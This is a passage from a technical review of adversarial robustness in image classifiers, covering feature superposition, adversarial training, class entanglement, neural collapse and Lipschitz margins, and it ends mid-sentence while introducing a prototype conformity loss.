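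A direct test would be to reduce the overlap between features in the hidden layers of an image classifier, change nothing else, and see whether robust accuracy improves. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this. The first step would be to find the features that an attack uses, and Stevinson and colleagues have some preliminary results from a larger vision transformer. They took images that the network classified correctly, attacked them until it got every one wrong, and then replaced the activations of one layer at a time with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Accuracy recovered to only 1% or 2% in the earlier layers they tested and to 11% in the last. The reconstructions therefore keep most of what makes the attack work, so researchers could at least look for it among the autoencoder's features. Stevinson and colleagues did not measure whether the features involved overlap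 more than others.

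## Does training against attacks reduce the overlap between features?

Adversarial training reduces overlap between features in toy models. These small networks store fewer features, and the features they keep interfere less with each other. The evidence for image classifiers is mixed. One measure suggests that robust networks have less superposition, while another rises after adversarial training in some networks and falls in others. Both measures are indirect, so the results may not contradict each other.

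Under the superposition account, attackers mainly exploit interference between overlapping features. If that is right, a network trained to withstand attacks should learn to overlap its features less. Two older theories of adversarial training help explain how that could happen: the network either gives up some of its features or keeps nearly all of them and cleans them.

### Useful but fragile features

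Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because images contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, which is broader than a direction in a layer. With two classes labelled *y* = −1 and *y* = +1, and *f* scaled to have mean zero and variance one, a feature is useful if

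$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\, f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

and robustly useful if this stays positive under the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x + \delta)\,\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on clean images but not under attack. Suppose $y f(x)$ averages 0.3 on clean images and an attacker can shift *f* by 0.5. The average under attack is then −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. A feature that averages 0.9 on clean images would still average 0.4 under the same attack. Ordinary training uses both kinds of feature because both lower the loss on clean images.

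The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They changed each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A dog with an imperceptible change might be labelled "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy when the new classes were picked at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

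Some of that 63.3% could come from slight changes to robust features. A second version of the experiment rules this out by giving all images of one class the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would then learn to predict the wrong class and do worse than guessing on the real test set. The new network still classified 43.7% of that set correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

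They also built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. A new network given ordinary training on these images had good accuracy on unattacked images and substantial robustness. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

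These experiments show that networks use fragile features, but not that every attack depends on them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which contain no such features. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

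Superposition could be compatible with either kind. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network learns something real from the mislabelled images because the attack consists of small amounts of many useful features that all overlap with the target. They did not test this explanation, which would probably require the old and new networks to arrange their features in similar ways, as the transfer of attacks did in the toy classifiers.

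If adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and needs less overlap. But it may not be able to discard these features on their own. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to the patterns behind robust features, while others respond to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. They call the tied features entangled, a term that here describes patterns in images, not angles between directions in a layer. A network could drop a feature that responds to an artefact without losing anything else, but to drop an entangled feature it might have to change how it detects the larger pattern.

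### Cleaning features instead of dropping them

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed that adversarial training mostly corrects a small part of nearly every feature that ordinary training has learned. In their account, it doesn't add robust features or remove fragile ones.

They proved this for a network with one hidden layer and a simple kind of data. Each input is a sum of a few patterns out of a large set, possibly with noise, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the pattern strengths. All the patterns are at right angles. After ordinary training, the weights of many neurons have the form

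$$w = \alpha\, m_1 + \sum_{l \geq 2} \beta_l\, m_l$$

where $m_1$ is the pattern that the neuron detects and the other $m_l$ are all the remaining patterns. Each $\beta_l$ is tiny, but there are very many of them. Allen-Zhu and Li call this sum a dense mixture.

An example shows why the mixture is harmless on clean inputs but dangerous under attack. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, α = 1, and every $\beta_l$ is either 0.01 or −0.01. A clean input of length 1 contains 100 of these patterns, each with strength 0.1 or −0.1. The mixture adds about 100 terms of size 0.001 to the neuron's input. Their signs vary, so they typically total around 0.01, well below the 0.1 that the neuron's own pattern contributes when present.

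An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can change all 10,000 patterns by 0.001 each, matching the sign of each change to that pattern's sign in the mixture. This changes the neuron's input by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1, as much as the neuron's own pattern would contribute. The signs in the mixture follow the labelling rule and are the same for all neurons, so the same attack affects all of them at once. It also works on separately trained networks. Without the mixture, the attack would change the neuron's input by only 0.001, which the neuron's threshold could filter out.

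Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training leaves such a network with almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data, and that adversarial training with a one-step attack makes it robust to every attack within the same size limit. The same network can represent a robust solution that fits the clean data equally well. Ordinary training doesn't find it because each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, which gradually builds up the mixture.

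They looked for the same thing in real networks by measuring the cosine similarity between each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training. They expected it to be high for most neurons (above 0.8, for instance), while similarity to the random starting weights stayed low (below 0.2, for instance). They report this pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-34, the ordinary networks had over 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained networks had over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy. So a fairly small change in the weights' direction accompanied a large change in robustness. However, the comparison requires starting adversarial training from the ordinary network, which could keep the weights similar. A network trained against attacks from the beginning might learn different features.

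The dense mixture closely resembles interference, since in both cases many small contributions add up under attack. But this model has no more patterns than dimensions, and its hidden layer has more neurons than there are patterns, so the network does not have to mix them. Allen-Zhu and Li chose patterns at right angles to show that the mixture comes from gradient descent and not from overlap in the data. Their result is a counterexample to the idea that this kind of vulnerability requires superposition. It also means that adversarial training could reduce interference without reducing the number of features.

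### Adversarial training in the toy model

Gorton and Lewis tested the prediction in the toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. They trained networks on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and attacked inputs, with attacks up to a tenth of the input's length. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones.

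In a closer comparison of one ordinary and one robust network, the mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary network. Attacked inputs activated many overlapping features in the ordinary network, but in the robust network they activated about as few as clean inputs did. Ordinary and robust networks trained at the same sparsity had very similar arrangements of features, although the features overlapped less in the robust networks.

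Gorton and Lewis explain this as a change in what training minimizes. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average, so features can overlap a lot if they rarely occur together. Adversarial training has to keep interference low even in the worst case, when an attacker deliberately activates overlapping features together.

A simpler possibility is that adversarial training only shortens the feature directions. The number of features per dimension is computed from the squared lengths of these directions, so it falls when they get shorter. Shrinking every direction by 10% lowers both this number and every overlap by 19%, without removing a feature or changing an angle. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, criticize the measure for this dependence on scale. Shorter directions would also weaken an attack, so adversarial training might well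 produce them.

As a check, Elimadi repeated the experiment at four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90 and counted the features each network dropped. He treated a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. The adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one at all four levels. Shrinkage may still explain part of the effect, but adversarially trained networks do store fewer features in this experiment.

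However, Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears there. At sparsities of 0.7 and below, both kinds of network dropped most features. At 0.98 and above, both kept all 100, because so few features were active at once that they hardly interfered with each other. Features of natural images are probably very sparse too, so it isn't clear that adversarial training removes features at the sparsities that matter for image classifiers.

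### Which features does the toy network drop?

Elimadi's main question was whether adversarial training removes the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. He changed the data so that he knew in advance which features were robust. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the first group robust and the second non-robust.

At all four levels of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had labelled non-robust. The ordinary network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and therefore less superposition.

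But Elimadi uses "non-robust" differently from Ilyas and colleagues. For them, a non-robust feature predicts the label, and an attack can reverse the prediction. Elimadi's toy network only rebuilds its input and has no labels to predict, and its non-robust features are the weak ones. He acknowledges that his version is an approximation, but the difference in meaning is large enough to affect the conclusion.

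The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.35 with these settings. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake about 20 to 45 of them at once. The budget is far too small to do this to a strong feature, which has a value of at least 4.7 when active. Missing a weak feature also adds only about 1/900 as much to the loss as missing a strong one, because errors are squared. The information the network drops is therefore both almost worthless and easy to destroy. Most accounts of adversarial training would predict this, including those that don't involve predictive but fragile patterns.

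A more informative experiment would separate strength from fragility, for example by giving all features the same strength and letting the attacker change only some of them. If the network then dropped the features the attacker could change, fragility would have to be the reason.

Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than kept ones, but the calculation can't work as written. The paper defines interference through the matrix $WW^\top$ and averages the result separately over kept and dropped features. In this model, *W* has 20 rows, one per dimension, and 100 columns, one per feature, so $WW^\top$ is a 20-by-20 matrix that compares dimensions. Comparing features requires the 100-by-100 matrix $W^\top W$.

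This may only be an error in the notation, and the code may use the right matrix. Even then, a dropped feature has a direction vector of almost zero length. Elimadi rescales *W* before computing the overlaps. If this gives every direction vector length one, the direction of a dropped feature may be little more than what was left over from training, and its overlap with other features would be weak evidence of why the network dropped it. The count of 70 doesn't depend on this calculation.

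### Sparse autoencoders on robust image classifiers

Nobody can count the features of an image classifier this way, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. They took ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained against L2 attacks with a maximum size of 0, 1, 3 or 5, where 0 means ordinary training. They trained autoencoders on the output of each of the four main stages to reconstruct the activations from only the 8, 16 or 32 most active entries in a learned dictionary. More robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction error for the same number of entries.

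Gorton and Lewis take the autoencoder's lower error on robust networks as evidence of less superposition. A layer with more features gives the autoencoder more to learn and probably has more features active on each image. Heavier overlap also makes it harder to tell which features are active. They say they can't think of anything else about robust networks that would lower the error.

Robust training might also improve the reconstructions of an autoencoder limited to 8 entries without making any two features overlap less. The autoencoder does better whenever fewer features are active per image, even if the network stores just as many in total. It also does better if the activations vary along only a few directions, because a small dictionary can cover those well.

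Gorton and Lewis also describe the networks inconsistently. They call them ResNet-18 but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of ResNet-50, a larger network. The widths in ResNet-18 are 64, 128, 256 and 512. This doesn't affect the comparison between robust and ordinary networks if all of them had the same architecture, but any estimate of features per dimension would be off by a factor of four.

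Gorton and Lewis's other autoencoder result is that PGD raised the number of active features from 126 to 351 in the last stage. The increase was much smaller earlier in the network, from 73 to 101 in the third stage and from 62 to 76 in the second. They do not report how this increase differs between ordinary and robust image classifiers. A smaller increase in robust networks would suggest that adversarial training had closed off this route of attack, as it seems to in the toy model.

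### A feature count that can go up

Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders but measured something else. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share $p_i$ of the layer's activity. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

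Four entries with equal shares give *F* = 4. If the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.21 and *F* is 3.36, because two of the entries contribute little. If one entry has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, *F* is 1.18.

They measure superposition by dividing *F* by the number of units, *N*. In a layer with two units, the three cases give *F*/*N* values of 2, 1.68 and 0.59. If each dictionary entry is a real feature, a value above one means the layer uses more features than it has dimensions. Features can still overlap when the value is below one. In the last case, four features share two dimensions, but the value is low because three of them are rarely or weakly active.

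In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. But *F* contains no information about the angles between directions, and it can rise either because a layer has more features or because the layer uses the same features more evenly.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with PGD at several budgets and compared their effective features with those of ordinary networks. They trained fully connected networks (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs) on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes from two to ten, as well as the networks' width.

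| Networks and task | Change in effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| MLPs and CNNs, two classes | growth, up to twice as many |
| MLPs and CNNs, three classes | growth at a small budget, then decline at a large one |
| MLPs and CNNs, ten classes | decline of up to 60%, mainly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | decline for every number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | growth, even with ten classes |
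| ResNet-18, early layers | decline of up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, last two stages | growth, up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of its width, last stages | no growth |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is compared with the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it loses some features. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two small datasets, shifted the results towards a decline in features, as this explanation predicts. Other results fit less well. Some MLPs had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the trends were clearer in CNNs than in MLPs for no known reason.

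In the narrowest networks, the number of features may decline simply because the networks learn little. A network with eight hidden units may fail to learn the task under strong attacks. The analysis does not rule this out, because it relates the number of features to the training budget and not to the robust accuracy that the network reached.

The growth in effective features in the late ResNet layers is the most serious problem for the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Absolute numbers would make the result stronger, but Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to the ordinary network and advise against reading their counts as literal numbers of features. A layer that went from *F*/*N* = 0.2 to 0.8 would have four times as many effective features but could still keep them all at right angles. The late layers of a ResNet-18 trained on only ten classes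 might have had plenty of unused room before adversarial training.

If robust training really does increase superposition, then a network can become more robust without storing fewer features. This would not show that overlap is harmless, because robust training could reduce other weaknesses by more than the extra overlap adds vulnerability, or arrange the new features so that an attacker can't easily combine them.

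### Why the two measures could disagree

An invented example shows that the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same networks. In both networks, a layer has 100 units and 100 features, all at right angles, so there is no superposition. In the ordinary network, every image activates the same 20 features at varying strengths. In the robust network, each image activates only 8 features, but which 8 varies from image to image, and all 100 get equal use overall.

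An autoencoder that keeps 8 entries per image can rebuild the robust network's activations exactly, but not the ordinary network's, so robust training has reduced superposition by Gorton and Lewis's measure. If the 20 features of the ordinary network are equally active on average, *F* rises from 20 to 100, which is a fivefold increase in superposition by the measure of Bereska and colleagues. Yet no features overlap in either network. Real networks are unlikely to be this tidy, but robust training could plausibly change both how many features each image activates and how evenly the network uses them.

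The two groups also set up their autoencoders differently. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations to a common size and fixed the number of active entries. Bereska and colleagues used a fixed penalty on the total activity of the entries and list no rescaling among their settings. That penalty grows in proportion to the activations, while the squared reconstruction error grows with their square. If robust training doubled the size of the activations, the penalty would count for half as much relative to the error, and the autoencoder would use more entries. When the penalty was too weak in Bereska and colleagues' tests on a small artificial task, the feature count kept growing with the dictionary. Some of the increase in late ResNet layers could have this cause, but only if activations grew in exactly those layers.

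The choice of images can also affect the feature count, because attacked images can activate more features than clean ones, as Gorton and Lewis found. Bereska and colleagues pooled counts from both kinds of image to estimate the overall trends. When they plotted the two kinds separately, the gap between them was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.

Differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results, even if the measures are sound. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the toy model has five times as many features as dimensions. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in both cases, and Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in both. The number of features grew mostly on easy tasks or in wide networks. This is the most natural way to reconcile the results, but it is untested, because nobody seems to have measured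 effective features in robust ImageNet networks.

The attack budgets also differ widely. The ImageNet networks were trained against L2 changes of at most 5, or about 0.013 per pixel value if spread evenly over a standard image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the budgets went up to 0.3, apparently for every pixel. In three-class tasks, a small budget increased the number of features and a large one reduced it, so the size of the budget alone can determine whether the number rises or falls.

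The attack budgets for CIFAR-10 are uncertain, but they were probably much smaller than the reported range suggests, and perhaps close to the usual limit of 8/255. Bereska and colleagues give a range of 0 to 0.3 for all their experiments, and 0.3 is almost ten times the usual limit. However, their CIFAR-10 attack takes ten steps of 2/255, so it can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, or about 0.08, from its starting point. Their fitted trend would also imply more than tenfold growth in a full-width ResNet-18 over a range of 0.3, but the largest growth they report is fourfold.

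Applying both measures to the same networks would remove most of these differences. The toy model is the obvious place to start because its true overlaps are known. If a measure failed to detect the effect of adversarial training there, it would be hard to trust on other networks. For image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder on an ordinary and a robust network together, so that the two networks share a dictionary. Researchers could then see whether a fragile feature disappears, as in the account of Ilyas and colleagues, or survives in a cleaner form, as Allen-Zhu and Li would expect.

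## Are networks more robust when their classes are well separated?

Separating the classes does not by itself make a network robust. An ordinary network can gather each class into a tight cluster, with the clusters as far apart as possible, and still get every attacked image wrong. Networks trained against attacks sometimes form the same clusters, but they can be robust without them. Robustness depends on how far a small change to an image can move its representation, which the distances between clusters don't measure.

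It is still natural to expect separation to help. If a layer puts cats in one tight cluster and dogs in another far away, an attacker seems to need a large change to get from one to the other.

### Measuring how mixed the classes are

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured class entanglement with a loss that Salakhutdinov and Hinton had introduced in 2007. Take a batch of *b* images with representations $h_i$ and labels $y_i$. For each image, imagine picking another image from the batch at random, with closer images more likely to be picked. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that both images have the same class:

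$$\ell(T) = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \ln \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|h_i - h_k\|^2 / T}}$$

The loss is low when an image's neighbours mostly share its class and high when the classes are entangled. The temperature *T* sets how quickly the chance of picking an image falls with its distance.

For example, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, with {0, 1} as one class and {3, 4} as the other. At a temperature of 1, a point at distance 1 gets the weight $e^{-1} = 0.368$, a point at distance 2 gets $e^{-4} = 0.018$, and a point at distance 3 gets $e^{-9} = 0.00012$. From point 0, the chance of picking the other point in its class is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.00012), or 0.9997, which gives a loss of 0.0003. From point 1, the chance is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.018 + 0.00012), or 0.952, which gives a loss of 0.049. The other two points have the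 same losses by symmetry, so the average loss is about 0.025.

If the points stay where they are but the classes become {0, 3} and {1, 4}, each point's only classmate is 3 away, while a point of the other class is 1 away. The chance of picking the classmate drops to about 0.0003, and the average loss rises to about 8.0.

At a temperature of 100, the same two groupings have losses of 1.04 and 1.12, because all four points count as close together. Doubling every distance has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four, so the loss at a fixed temperature also depends on how large the activations are. Frosst and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by taking the lowest loss over all temperatures, which is 0 for the first grouping and 1.10 for the second.

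The loss can be low even when a class forms several clusters far from each other, as long as those clusters contain no points from other classes.

### Networks trained to mix their classes

Frosst and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 separated the classes only at the end of the network. During training, entanglement stayed roughly constant or rose in the first three blocks of layers. In the last block, it dropped at first and then rose again in every layer except the final one. This suggests that most hidden layers learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

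Frosst and colleagues then encouraged this mixing. They trained networks to classify correctly while keeping the classes entangled in the hidden layers:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \alpha \sum_{l} \ell_l, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The sum covers the hidden layers but not the output, which still has to separate the classes. Because α is negative, training raises the entanglement $\ell_l$ of each hidden layer. Average test accuracy improved slightly, for example from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST. An automated search on CIFAR-10 that allowed either sign for α also produced large negative values.

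The more relevant benefit was in detecting unusual inputs. Frosst and colleagues used a method called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which finds the training images closest to an input in each hidden layer. If most of those images have a different label from the one the network predicted, the prediction gets a low credibility score. In an ordinary network's hidden layers, attacked images landed among real ones. In an entangled network, they landed in a separate region with fewer neighbours from the predicted class, so credibility matched accuracy more closely. An entangled network trained on photographs of house numbers also put CIFAR-10 images in a separate cluster, whereas an ordinary one classified them as digits with high confidence.

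Attacks also transferred less well between entangled networks. But an attacker with access to the weights could still find adversarial examples, and Frosst and colleagues say they do not claim robustness. Their attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker could look for a change that produces the wrong class and also moves the hidden representations close to those of training images from that class, which might fool the detector too.

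They checked whether entanglement conflicts with robustness by comparing an ordinary MNIST network with one trained against PGD attacks. PGD-trained networks were then the most robust kind of model for that dataset.

| Layer | Entanglement, ordinary network | Entanglement, PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected layer | 1.75 | 0.46 |
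| Output | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Frosst and colleagues emphasize the convolutional layers, where the robust network was more entangled, but it was much less entangled in the fully connected layer. The robust network seems to have kept its classes mixed for longer and then separated them more abruptly.

Even this is uncertain, because the comparison used one batch of 128 images and a fixed temperature of 100. If a layer's activations were very small, all the images would count as equally close at that temperature, and the loss would be about 2.4 however the classes were arranged. The losses in the robust network's convolutional layers are near that value, so smaller activations could explain part of the difference.

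Some later work has instead tried to gain robustness by separating the classes more. *3D-ANC* (2025), for example, proposes spacing the class centres equally in networks that recognize three-dimensional shapes. This arrangement is based on a state that ordinary networks can reach without any special loss.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after they fitted practically all of their training images. They did this with three architectures on seven datasets. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with the angles as large as possible. This arrangement is a simplex. With *C* classes, the angle θ between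 any two means satisfies

$$\cos \theta = -\frac{1}{C - 1}$$

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The weights of the final layer line up with the class means, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named the whole process neural collapse.

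They argued that it makes networks more robust, partly on theoretical grounds. Suppose a representation is its class mean plus a little random noise, and no mean can be longer than 1. As the noise gets smaller, the simplex becomes the arrangement with the fewest errors. For ten classes, the means are 1.49 apart in a simplex and 1.41 apart when they are at right angles. But this argument is about random noise added to the representation, whereas an attacker chooses a change to the image, and the network's earlier layers determine how that change affects the representation.

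Papyan and colleagues also measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. They used 100 test images for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The size of the required change, relative to the image, grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the point where a network first fitted its training images and the end of training. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few combinations must have gained far more than the rest. The experiment also can't separate the effect of collapse from other effects of longer training.

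Many networks may never reach this state. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image and two text datasets.

Where collapse happens, it should remove one weakness of the final layer. Ten class directions in a simplex occupy only nine dimensions, so they have to overlap, and each pair has an inner product of −1/9. In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, the best attack from class *j* to class *k* changes input *i* in proportion to $v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. If the directions form a simplex, this is −1/9 − (−1/9) = 0 for every *i* other than *j* and *k*, so changing those inputs doesn't help the attacker. A toy classifier like this would follow the labelling rule exactly and have no adversarial examples. So if a collapsed image classifier is easy to fool, the weakness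 probably arises before the final layer.

### Attacks on collapsed networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether the simplex persists under attack. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for both to reach neural collapse, and then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacked images, grouped by their true class, formed neither tight clusters nor a simplex.

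When the attacked images were grouped by predicted class, the average representation of each group pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of that wrong class. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. The attack only pushes an image away from its true class, so it could have left the images in the empty space between clusters instead.

They also ran targeted attacks, which pushed every image of one class towards the next class in a fixed order. All of them succeeded. The class means of the attacked images again had nearly equal angles between them, close to the original simplex, but they differed in length, and the individual images were more spread out.

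Random noise had almost no effect on the clusters. Su and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value, which typically has about the same L2 length as the largest change the attack could make. The clusters withstand changes only in typical directions, and an attacker can pick an unusual one.

### Collapse in robust networks

Adversarially trained networks can collapse too. Su and colleagues trained networks against PGD until they classified all training images correctly, both clean and attacked. The class means of the clean images formed a simplex, and so did those of the attacked images, although the attacked images were more spread out around their means. As training went on, the angle between each class's clean and attacked means shrank towards zero.

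Su and colleagues conclude from attacks on training images that adversarial training makes the simplex resilient. But representations of training data tend to collapse when a network fits that data perfectly. On attacked test images, the representations did not form a simplex, and robust accuracy was below 40%. Aligned simplices on the training set are therefore weak evidence of how a network will handle an attack on a new image.

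Another method produced robust networks with no collapse at all. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty for giving different predictions on a clean image *x* and its attacked version $\tilde{x}$:

$$L_{\text{classification}}(f(x), y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\right)$$

The second term measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Su and colleagues set β to 6. Training drove both terms towards zero, but the measures of collapse stayed about ten times further from their ideal values than after standard adversarial training, and no simplex formed. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

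Neural collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Ordinary networks collapse and remain fragile, while TRADES networks are fairly robust without collapsing. This fits with Frosst and colleagues' view that less separation doesn't necessarily make a network more vulnerable. *CCAR* (2026) goes further and argues that the simplex is the wrong target because it spreads class information over all dimensions.

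Su and colleagues also built a simple classifier from each layer of ordinary networks, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. In early layers, this classifier was right on about 40% of attacked images, even though the full network got all of them wrong. The attacks targeted the full network, not the simple classifier, so the 40% isn't a measure of robust accuracy. But attacked images clustered about as well as clean ones in the early layers, and moved away from their true class only in later layers.

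### Why distance between clusters is not enough

The missing quantity is how much the network stretches small changes. Let φ be the map from an image to its representation. Its Lipschitz constant *L* is the smallest number for which

$$\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\| \leq L \, \|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of images. Let $m(x)$ be the distance from the representation of *x* to the nearest decision boundary in that layer. To alter the prediction, a change δ has to move the representation at least that far:

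$$m(x) \leq \|\varphi(x + \delta) - \varphi(x)\| \leq L \, \|\delta\|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\delta\| \geq \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

The margin in the input is therefore at least *m*/*L*, the margin in the representation divided by the Lipschitz constant. Moving the classes apart increases *m*, but the guarantee improves only if *L* grows by a smaller factor. For example, multiplying all representations by ten makes both *m* and *L* ten times larger, so the guarantee stays the same. If the final layer compensates for the new scale, the network is exactly as easy to fool as before.

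The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be very large because stretching compounds from layer to layer. If each of 18 layers stretches some direction by a factor of 1.5, and those directions line up, the network stretches a change in the input almost 1,500-fold. This could explain why attacked images still look normal in early layers but end up in the wrong cluster at the end.

A network with a large *L* can still be robust, because *L* is the most the network stretches distances between any two inputs, and that stretching may occur far from any real image. The true margin can therefore be much larger than *m*/*L*.

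Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, proved that representations of clean inputs can't guarantee robustness by themselves. The proof uses a data set of four examples, each with two numbers *u* and *v* between 0 and 1. Both examples of class 1 have *u* = 0.25, and both examples of class 2 have *u* = 0.75. The network computes a two-dimensional representation. Its second coordinate depends only on *v* and plays no part in the decision. Its first coordinate is

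$$a(u) = 0.98 \, (2 - 4u)$$

The network predicts class 1 if *a* is positive and class 2 if it is negative. Since *a* is 0.98 for class 1 and −0.98 for class 2, every example has a margin of 0.98 in the representation. The map stretches changes in the input by at most a factor of 3.92, which guarantees an input margin of at least 0.98/3.92 = 0.25. This is exactly the distance to the decision boundary at *u* = 0.5.

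We can now add a narrow spike to *a* beside each class. The spike for class 1 starts at *u* = 0.25, lowers *a* by 1.96 at *u* = 0.26, and ends at *u* = 0.27. The spike for class 2 has the same shape but raises *a*, starting at *u* = 0.75. Both spikes are zero at the examples, so the four representations, the separation between classes, the soft nearest neighbour loss and the classification loss all stay the same. But moving a class 1 example from *u* = 0.25 to *u* = 0.26 now gives *a* = 0.94 − 1.96 = −1.02, and the network classifies it as class 2. The largest stretch has risen from 3.92 to about 200, and the guaranteed margin has fallen from 0.25 to 0.005. Narrower spikes of the same height would bring the margin as close to zero as we like.

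If the input had only two numbers, a few extra test examples would probably reveal such spikes. But an image has thousands of values, and a network could have many directions of extreme stretching that natural images and random noise almost never follow. Such directions would produce the contrast that Su and colleagues found between noise and attacks of the same length.

Adversarial training addresses the stretching more directly by penalizing a network whenever a small change to a training image moves the representation across a boundary. But nothing forces the network to be equally stable around images it has not seen, which would explain why robust accuracy can be perfect on the training set and below 40% on the test set.

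Alqithami also used a training penalty to tighten the classes in real networks, ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes without adversarial training. Averaged over two late layers, the spread within classes fell from about 4.0 to about 1.6 times the spread between classes. Clean accuracy rose from 71.5% to 73.4%, but accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 was 0.010% without the penalty and 0.003% with it. The classes were still far from collapsed even with the penalty. The attack also defeated both networks almost completely, so smaller perturbations might have shown a difference.

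## Do training methods that rearrange the classes survive strong attacks?

Training methods that only rearrange the classes have mostly failed against strong attacks. Two of the best known kept about 30% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images in their creators' tests, but less than 1% in later tests. Networks trained with both such a method and adversarial training have some real robustness, but it isn't clear that the rearrangement adds anything to what adversarial training achieves alone.

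### Pushing the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial examples mainly on classes that lie too close together inside the network. Their prototype conformity loss gives every class *c* a centre $w_c$, which the network learns. For an image of class *y* with representation *h*, and *k* classes in total, the loss is

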